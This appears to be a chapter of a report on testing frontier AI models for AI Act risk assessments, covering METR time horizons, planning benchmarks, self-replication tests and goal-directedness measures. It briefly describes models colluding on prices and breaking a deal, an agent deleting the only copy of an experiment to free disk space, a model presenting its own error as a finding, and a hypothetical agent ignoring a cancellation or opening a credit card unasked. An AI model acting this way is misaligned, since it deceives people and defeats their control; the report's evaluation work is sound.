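In early 2026, measured horizons rose quickly and became less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guessed rather than measured.

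The task set was running out of problems that the best models could not solve. METR (2026) noted in March that it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When a model solves nearly everything, the analyst has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and small choices in the analysis begin to matter. METR reported that correcting a single mistake in the statistical model cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. In May, it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

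METR updated the task set in November. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks remove the old ceiling, but uncertainty remains because METR has to rely on estimates of how long people would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research, and in the full title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

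Growth remained exponential on at least some capabilities. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, while Cotra says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. In nine months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 57 hours if it doubled every four months, but to about 29 hours if it doubled every seven. A provider therefore needs to test its own model instead of estimating its horizon from the trend.

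The trend is nevertheless more certain than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as known exactly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as times differ between individuals. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

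The leading models of December 2026 are considerably more capable than Opus 4.6, so their horizons on such tasks are very probably longer than a working day. A reported difference between two of them of 40 versus 50 hours would mean little, because even for earlier models METR put the uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone at about a factor of two in either direction.

### Objections to the measure

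METR's graph cannot show that AI may soon replace much of the workforce, because the tasks it covers are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some critics object to people using it that way, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople doing so. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

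The focus on software is less of a drawback for an assessment under the AI Act, because a model that attacked a network or got around its own shutdown would do so largely through software. The results are therefore directly relevant to large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. They are much less informative about whether a model could run a laboratory or win someone's trust over several weeks.

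A more serious weakness is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, which may be far less than an experienced colleague would achieve. Code that passes every test may also be unacceptable to maintainers, and METR reports that agents' results fall substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

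The time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. In the invented example, it falls from four hours at 50% success to 48 minutes at 80% and just over a minute at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Yet a company that wants to leave an agent in charge of payments may need the 99% figure, while an attacker who can easily try again may accept 50% or much less. A provider should choose the rate that fits the harm in each scenario before it sets any risk threshold.

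Statisticians have also questioned the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published the method, succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. The article also objects to drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples in the part of the range that mattered most.

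Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required less improvement in ability than the graph suggests. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption, which is reassuring for current models.

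METR found in its own checks that fitting reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also make the slope of METR's curve shallower than it should be. In an assessment, a provider should show the success rate in each band of task lengths beside the fitted curve, so that readers can see how many tasks the headline figure is based on.

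### Machine-learning research tasks

AI research is a special case because the Code treats the ability to automate it as a possible source of loss of control. A model that could improve its successors without help might leave people less time to notice a problem and respond. METR's suite already includes tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. These test whether a model can finish a defined task, but a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth the effort.

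METR has started to test this kind of judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers marked them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are weak evidence of a lasting limit, given how much the models improved in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

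A different kind of experiment measures how much an AI model helps a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

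Random assignment makes the comparison between the two models fairly convincing, but the pilot was small and covered only one task. It also measured how well the models assist people. A model could double a person's speed by answering questions well and still be unable to do the job alone, so a provider should keep such results separate from its evidence on autonomy.

Evidence from inside a laboratory could answer the question more directly, but outsiders may not be able to check it. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Newsroom America describes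 the assessment's finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

### Tests of autonomous replication

For a long time, standard benchmarks did not cover some of the abilities that matter most for loss of control. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code, and validated the results against a sample labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None dealt with self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight.

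Prandi and colleagues show that a provider could score very well on famous benchmarks without learning anything about these abilities. The six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and the study deliberately left out coding tests, so the result does not show that nobody tests for these abilities.

Government institutes have built more direct tests. To replicate without help, a model would have to obtain computing power, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), start the copy on another machine and keep it running. Because it would be irresponsible to test this by releasing a model onto the internet, the UK AI Security Institute tests the steps separately in controlled environments.

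In results the institute published in 2025, the leading models managed many of the steps involved in replicating themselves under simple conditions. They had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long, and the institute judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so a provider cannot use that judgement as evidence about a 2026 model.

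It is also hard to calculate a success rate for the whole sequence from the rates for separate stages. Multiplying them gives too high a figure if a mistake in one stage spoils the next, and too low a figure if the model can retry a failed stage. Tests of separate stages are most informative when a model consistently fails a stage that it cannot avoid. If it passes them all, the provider needs to run an end-to-end test in a sealed environment or assume in its risk scenarios that the model can replicate itself.

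### Agents in everyday use

Records of real use show how models cope with work that nobody designed as a test, and how much freedom people give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

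The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines where the agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. A test that gives a model a small budget could therefore understate what the model does for a customer who can spend that much.

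In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to criticize forecasts based on METR's graph. Naam estimates METR-style horizons from an index of general capability and compares them with the companies' internal results at 80% success. For matched models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

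Part of that gap comes from Naam's method, since the long horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements. But a 12-minute horizon can be consistent with the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. If both describe the same kind of work, the logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and a slope of roughly 0.4, shallower than in either invented example. Length would then be a rather weak predictor of success. The large difference between checking training runs and writing inference code suggests that the type of task matters at least as much.

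Usage data are biased because people choose what to delegate. If they give agents only the jobs that agents do well, the success rate will overstate the model's ability. If they delegate harder work as they gain confidence, the rate may stay flat even though the model is improving. To track changes in ability, a provider needs to record the difficulty of each job as well as its result, and to count separately the cases in which a person stepped in.

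A small commercial trial shows how much an agent's performance can depend on its environment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to employees' tastes, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

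The models date from 2025, so the losses don't show how well current models would perform. The comparison between the two offices is still useful because people at the newspaper could manipulate the agent. A test in the developer's own office had given little reason to expect it to do so badly there. A provider's "expected context of use" has to include customers who try to take advantage of the agent.

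### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Graders checked the models' work against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

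The group repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index fell short, so a provider could not rely on a high ranking as evidence that a model was ready for such work.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model did 65% of the job, because the easier requirements may account for much of the score, as Hong and colleagues explain. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into runnable experiments. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back.

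One reason for the gap between benchmarks and professional work is that professionals have to get nearly everything right. If a report has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. The model would score 90% on a benchmark that awards a point for each requirement, but an editor would send back almost two-thirds of its reports.

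Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is a matter of judgement or takes months to become clear. In Epoch's tests, the models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. Fable 5.1 produced a graphic cluttered with information even when given many examples of Epoch's house style, while an Epoch designer produced a simple chart.

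A model working alone also has to detect its own mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A benchmark would normally set that limit in advance, which would prevent this mistake.

These failures are good evidence that the models cannot yet take over such jobs without review, but that may change. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

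The employee standard is also wrong for many risk scenarios. A fraudulent message does not have to meet a professional standard of writing if the sender can reach 100,000 people and needs only a few to reply. An agent can damage a company's records without doing any task well. For each scenario, a provider should first decide how good the model's work would have to be to cause the harm, and then grade the test against that standard.

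## Testing how well a model plans

The jobs in Epoch's test required planning, specialist knowledge and judgement, so a rejected piece of work does not show which of them the model lacked. An assessor needs to separate planning from the other two, because the Code lists long-horizon planning as a separate capability. A good planner has to choose and revise steps, and also foresee what each step will change.

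A tester can largely remove the need for knowledge by giving the model all the rules. Persistence is harder to separate from planning, because a model that keeps trying may reach the same result as one that planned. For example, someone who opens a three-digit lock by trying all 1,000 codes has persisted but hardly planned. Testers can tell the two apart by counting the model's actions or by ending the test at the first illegal move.

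Planning also differs from execution, which is carrying out steps already chosen. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of planning. For example, if a model follows a correct procedure for 400 steps and then loses count, it has failed at execution, and a better plan would not have helped.

| Kind of test | What it mainly measures | Main weakness |
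|---|---|---|
| Formal puzzle | Finding a valid sequence of steps when the rules are known | Real work rarely has complete rules |
| Long simulation | Keeping to a plan and revising it over months of simulated time | A poor result may come from weak memory or poor knowledge of the business |
| Game against opponents | Anticipating how others will respond | The score depends on who the opponents are |
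| Forecasting | Foreseeing what will happen | A good forecaster may still be unable to bring an outcome about |

### Formal puzzles

A formal planning puzzle specifies a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted actions. In a delivery puzzle, for example, a truck can drive only between connected cities and can unload only a package it is carrying. A program called a validator carries out the model's plan line by line and rejects it at the first impossible action. Testers don't have to judge whether the plan looks sensible, and they can generate puzzles that the model has never seen.

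Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) built *PlanBench*, a set of such puzzles, because everyday planning questions made it hard to tell planning from recall. A model asked to plan a birthday party, for example, can repeat advice from its training data. Even the best models of the time did poorly on the puzzles. Kambhampati later wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that nothing in the training or use of language models suggested that they could do principled reasoning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than its predecessors but still failed many of the puzzles.

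Later reasoning models overturned the general claim. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new puzzles in eight domains from an international planning competition. They also replaced every name with a random string, so that the models couldn't infer what an action did from a word like "drive". They compared the models with specialised planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition.

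| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

These puzzles were also much larger. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, PlanBench used at most five blocks and plans of up to 16 steps. The new puzzles had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in another domain.

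Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle despite the scrambled names, so recall may have helped it. But it did so in only four of the eight domains, and in the other four it solved just seven fewer puzzles when the names were scrambled. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the leading models, so an assessor should assume that the best models of December 2026 can plan well when the rules are complete.

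The critics now focus on efficiency and reliability. Specialised planners solve many of these puzzles in seconds on one processor, while a language model needs far more computing power and cannot guarantee a valid plan. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends having language models write planning programs that people can verify and reuse. For a risk assessment, this means testing the model both with and without a code editor, because an agent that can write and run a planner does not have to find every step itself.

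### What a success rate can hide

Some critics also argue that testers should check every action. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 puzzles, ten of which had no solution. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable puzzles when it wrote out the whole plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%.

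Acting step by step should not have been harder, because a model could have written the full plan first and then carried it out. It could also have inspected the current state before each action, but models did so before only 7.3% of actions. They identified a puzzle as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts. The models were older ones without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Including impossible puzzles is still useful, because a benchmark with only solvable ones cannot test whether a model gives up when it should.

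An overall score can also combine different abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to 1,040 planning questions and found that two abilities explained most of the pattern in the answers. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is reasoning about the whole problem, such as whether a goal is reachable and what must happen on the way to it. Increasing model size and reasoning length improved the first ability but made little difference to the second.

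In the best-fitting statistical model, strength in one ability could not make up for weakness in the other. An AI model with a 90% chance of getting the local part of a question right and a 40% chance of getting the rest right would have a 36% chance of answering correctly (0.9 × 0.4). The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models. But a high puzzle score alone would not show that a leading model is an exception. In Blocksworld, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from there, a reliable method that requires little understanding of the whole problem.

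Tests with unfamiliar rules make such ready-made methods less useful. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, the model receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model takes, so it gains little by trying everything. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier model of that name had already used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

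Results on spatial puzzles are more mixed. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about how shapes and spaces connect, GPT-6 Astra solved 81.87% of easy planning tasks, compared with 99.87% for people, and only 17.73% of hard ones. A provider should therefore not infer from a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score that its model can plan every kind of task, particularly those involving physical layouts.

### Running a business for months

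A long simulation tests whether a model can keep its decisions consistent when each one affects the next. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model ran a simulated vending machine. One run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed after about 18 days because the model made a small error, treating orders as delivered before they arrived, and never checked it against the stock records. When restocking failed, it emailed executives who did not exist, announced that the business had closed and complained about the fees it still had to pay.

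*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger version with 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 180 days of trading. Orders take about three days to arrive, products expire, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The model starts with 40,000 yuan and no information about what customers want. The study compares the model with a simple program that sets stock levels by fixed rules.

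All 15 runs by five models made money, so every run would have passed a test based only on profit. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule-based program on average, with 309,000 yuan in cash and stock compared with the program's 211,000 or so. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. The test did not include the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and each model ran only three times in a single simulated world.

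The runs also tested how well the models revised their plans, and some models repeated their mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out four lots of a product when only three units were left. It corrected the order, then made the same four impossible requests on day 168. In one Kimi K3 run, the model kept reordering a fixed bundle of 21 products, even though it already had 2,158 unsold units of one of them. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although changes in demand and accumulated stock may explain part of the slowdown.

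Realism makes such tests harder to repeat. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so the same offer may get a different answer in each run. Scripted suppliers remove that variation but may be easier to predict. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a sequel with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model's score is an average of five simulated years. The sequel's developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year. That estimate does not come from people who played the simulation, so an assessor should not treat it as a measured human score.

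### Opponents and forecasts

An opponent makes planning harder because the right next step depends on their reply. If the opponent has three possible replies to each of five moves, a plan may have to cover 243 sequences of replies. A fixed list of steps is of little use here, so the planner needs a rule for what to do in each case.

Andon Labs tested planning by having Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

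The broken agreement could have been a planned deception or a later reaction to poor sales. To find out, a tester could restart the simulation many times just after the proposal, with good sales in some runs and poor sales in others. If the model undercut its rivals even when sales were good, planned deception would be more likely. Testers also need to interpret rankings carefully, since a model that beats two weak competitors may lose to a better one.

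Forecasting tests measure foresight without requiring the model to act. The model gives probabilities for events that happen after its training data ends, and the tester scores them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

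Forecasting questions used to test planning should be about the effects of actions, because a model could forecast an election well from opinion polls without knowing how to influence it. In a business simulation, the tester could ask the model how likely a supplier is to accept an offer, then have it make the offer and compare the result with the prediction. A model that predicts the effects of its actions well but still chooses bad ones has a different weakness from one that cannot predict them.

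### How errors compound

A formula extends the earlier example of a model that gets 99% of steps right to other error rates and task lengths. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is p^n. To find the longest task that a model can complete with probability *s*, set p^n equal to *s* and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

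| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps | about 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 690 steps | about 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps | about 1,050 steps |

When a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its error rate falls to a tenth, and the longest task it can feasibly complete becomes about ten times as long. This improvement would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, so a provider cannot assume that a model with a slightly better score is only slightly better at long tasks.

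The formula doesn't account for a model correcting its errors. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors without lasting damage, only 0.1% of steps cause a failure, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The formula also assumes that steps are independent, which is false when an error spoils later steps, as the misread units did in the earlier example.

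Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving models both the knowledge and the plan. The models received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they got another word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models made almost no errors on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

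The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not. A separate test measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is much simpler than most of the work agents do, so the result is better read as an upper limit.

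Errors persist in more realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Software agents often recovered because error messages and tests exposed mistakes they had missed. Agents operating a computer more often noticed the problem but stayed stuck.

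Repeating a step and taking a majority vote helps only with random errors. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But *LEAD* (2026) found that on certain steps of a checkers puzzle, models kept giving the same wrong answer, so extra votes did not help, while having the model simulate several moves ahead did. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that judged one step at a time rarely recovered from an early short-sighted choice, while agents that compared longer sequences of steps recovered much more often.

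Longer tasks can also change which kinds of mistake matter. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude 4, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. A provider that applied the formula to errors measured only on short tasks would miss this change.

### Evidence of planning inside models

Researchers can also look for a plan inside a model before it appears in the text. In 2025, Anthropic looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found that the model planned ahead for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the example to distinguish planning from improvisation. A model that plans chooses "rabbit" in advance and writes a line that leads to it, while one that improvises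 writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

A model might contain an early trace of the final word without using it, so *What's the plan?* (2026) sets two conditions for planning. The early trace must influence the final word, and the words in between must make that ending more likely. The paper reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

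Other studies have found weaker evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of Qwen-3 models to favour a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme, which meets the first condition. But when the researchers supplied the words leading up to the new rhyme and removed the alteration, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so those words had done little to prepare for the new one.

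In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) detected the coming rhyme in three families of models when the models had only reached the end of the first line. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to write the second line. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. These differences may come from the models or the methods, so the experiments do not yet show how common this kind of planning is.

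The rhyme studies show that a model trained to predict the next word can prepare for a later one, which weakens the argument that word-by-word writing rules out planning. But choosing the ending of a line of verse, which has only about ten words, is very different from planning a 40-step attack on a network. Finding no internal plan would not be reassuring either, because an agent can write its plan in a file and consult it later.

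### What an assessor should record

An assessor should report the number of steps in the longest reliable plan, along with the success rate and the type of task. Establishing a high success rate takes many runs. Even 100 successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is at least about 97%, and supporting a claim of 99% would take about 300. METR's time horizon cannot replace this measure because it measures how long a person would need for a task, not how many steps a plan has.

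To measure recovery, a tester can introduce a disruption at a known point, such as a cancelled delivery or a password that stops working, and compare the results with undisturbed runs. If 80 of 100 undisturbed runs succeed but only 48 of 100 disrupted ones do, the model keeps 60% of its performance. The tester should also record how many steps passed before the model responded and what damage it did in the meantime. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent completed its task but deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space.

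People may have to find the first mistake, since none of the six leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges located it in more than a third of the software and computer-use runs. At least one disruption should make the goal impossible, so that the right response is to stop and report the problem. A model that carries on may not have recognised that the goal is impossible, or it may be unwilling to stop. Checking for unwillingness requires a separate test of the model's goals.

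When assessors test a model against an adversary, they should choose opponents that fit the scenario. For a cyberattack, these could be a script that blocks known methods, a strong current model defending the network and a team of human security experts. Assessors should report results for each opponent separately, because an average would hide how much a capable defender reduces the risk. A model that breaks into 70% of undefended test networks but only 5% of those with an active defender is still a serious threat to a small hospital with nobody watching its network at night.

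## Testing what goals a model pursues and how persistently

A planning test can show that an agent is able to reach an outcome, but not whether it would give that outcome up if its operator changed their mind. The Code deals with this under "goal-pursuing", which it puts in one item with harmful resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. In their study of benchmarks, Prandi and colleagues describe the whole item as "problematic agency behaviors". For testing purposes, it contains three separate questions:

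- Does the model make full use of its abilities to reach a goal that its user has set?
- Does it stop or change course when someone with the authority to do so tells it to?
- Does it pursue outcomes that nobody asked for?

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. A diligent agent checks every airline and tries different dates, as the customer wants. If the customer cancels the trip and the agent books a seat anyway, it is resisting correction. If the agent opens a credit card in the customer's name, it has done something nobody asked for, even though the card's discount makes the flight cheaper.

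People rarely state a goal completely. For example, a customer may not think to rule out a new credit card, and can fix the omission only if the agent asks first or accepts correction. Effort is welcome in an agent that stays within its authority and stops on request, but an agent that does neither causes more damage the harder it tries. A single score for goal pursuit could rate both agents the same.

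### Whether a model uses its full ability

A poor result can mean that a model lacks the skill for a task or that it didn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first testing the model on parts of the task. From those results they predict how well it would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully, and compare the prediction with its actual score:

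goal-directedness = (actual score − chance score) / (predicted score − chance score)

Suppose random choices would score 20, the model's skills predict a score of 80, and it scores 60. The ratio is (60 − 20) / (80 − 20), or about 0.67, so the model achieved two-thirds of the improvement over chance that its skills allow. A weaker model with a predicted score of 40 and an actual score of 38 would get 0.9, because it makes fuller use of its abilities even though it does the job worse. A ratio above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's abilities.

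In one task, each model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements would halve that error. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the full task.

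Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not eliminate the gap. The eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are of historical interest, but a provider can still use the method.

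A low ratio has more than one explanation. A model might be good at each part of a task but not see how to combine them. That would be a failure of planning, though it appears to have been rare, judging by the logs. Developers may also have trained the model to finish quickly, in which case it is giving up accuracy to pursue another goal.

In a risk assessment, a low ratio is a warning that the capability tests may understate what the model can do. If a model scores 60 on a simulated cyberattack when its separate skills predict 80, the provider should not report 60 as the limit of its ability, because a better prompt or further training might raise the score to 80. The ratio does not help answer the other two questions, because it measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt.

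### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A tester looking for goals that nobody set has to infer them from the system's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a particular goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

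Their example is a mouse that has cheese on either its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese but makes mistakes can predict a move towards the cheese with 80% probability. An observer who assumes nothing gives each direction 50%. The score is the difference between the average logarithms of the two predictions:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

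A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, because the first observer assumes as much randomness as the mouse's success rate allows and so adds no unsupported assumptions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The score measures how closely behaviour depends on an outcome, so the tester has to check separately whether the system is seeking or avoiding it.

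The tester can also try many possible goals and see which best explains the behaviour. This is useful when the tester doesn't know, for example, in which direction a content recommender might be trying to change its users' preferences. However, a system that strongly pursues an outcome the tester never thought to measure will still get a misleadingly low score.

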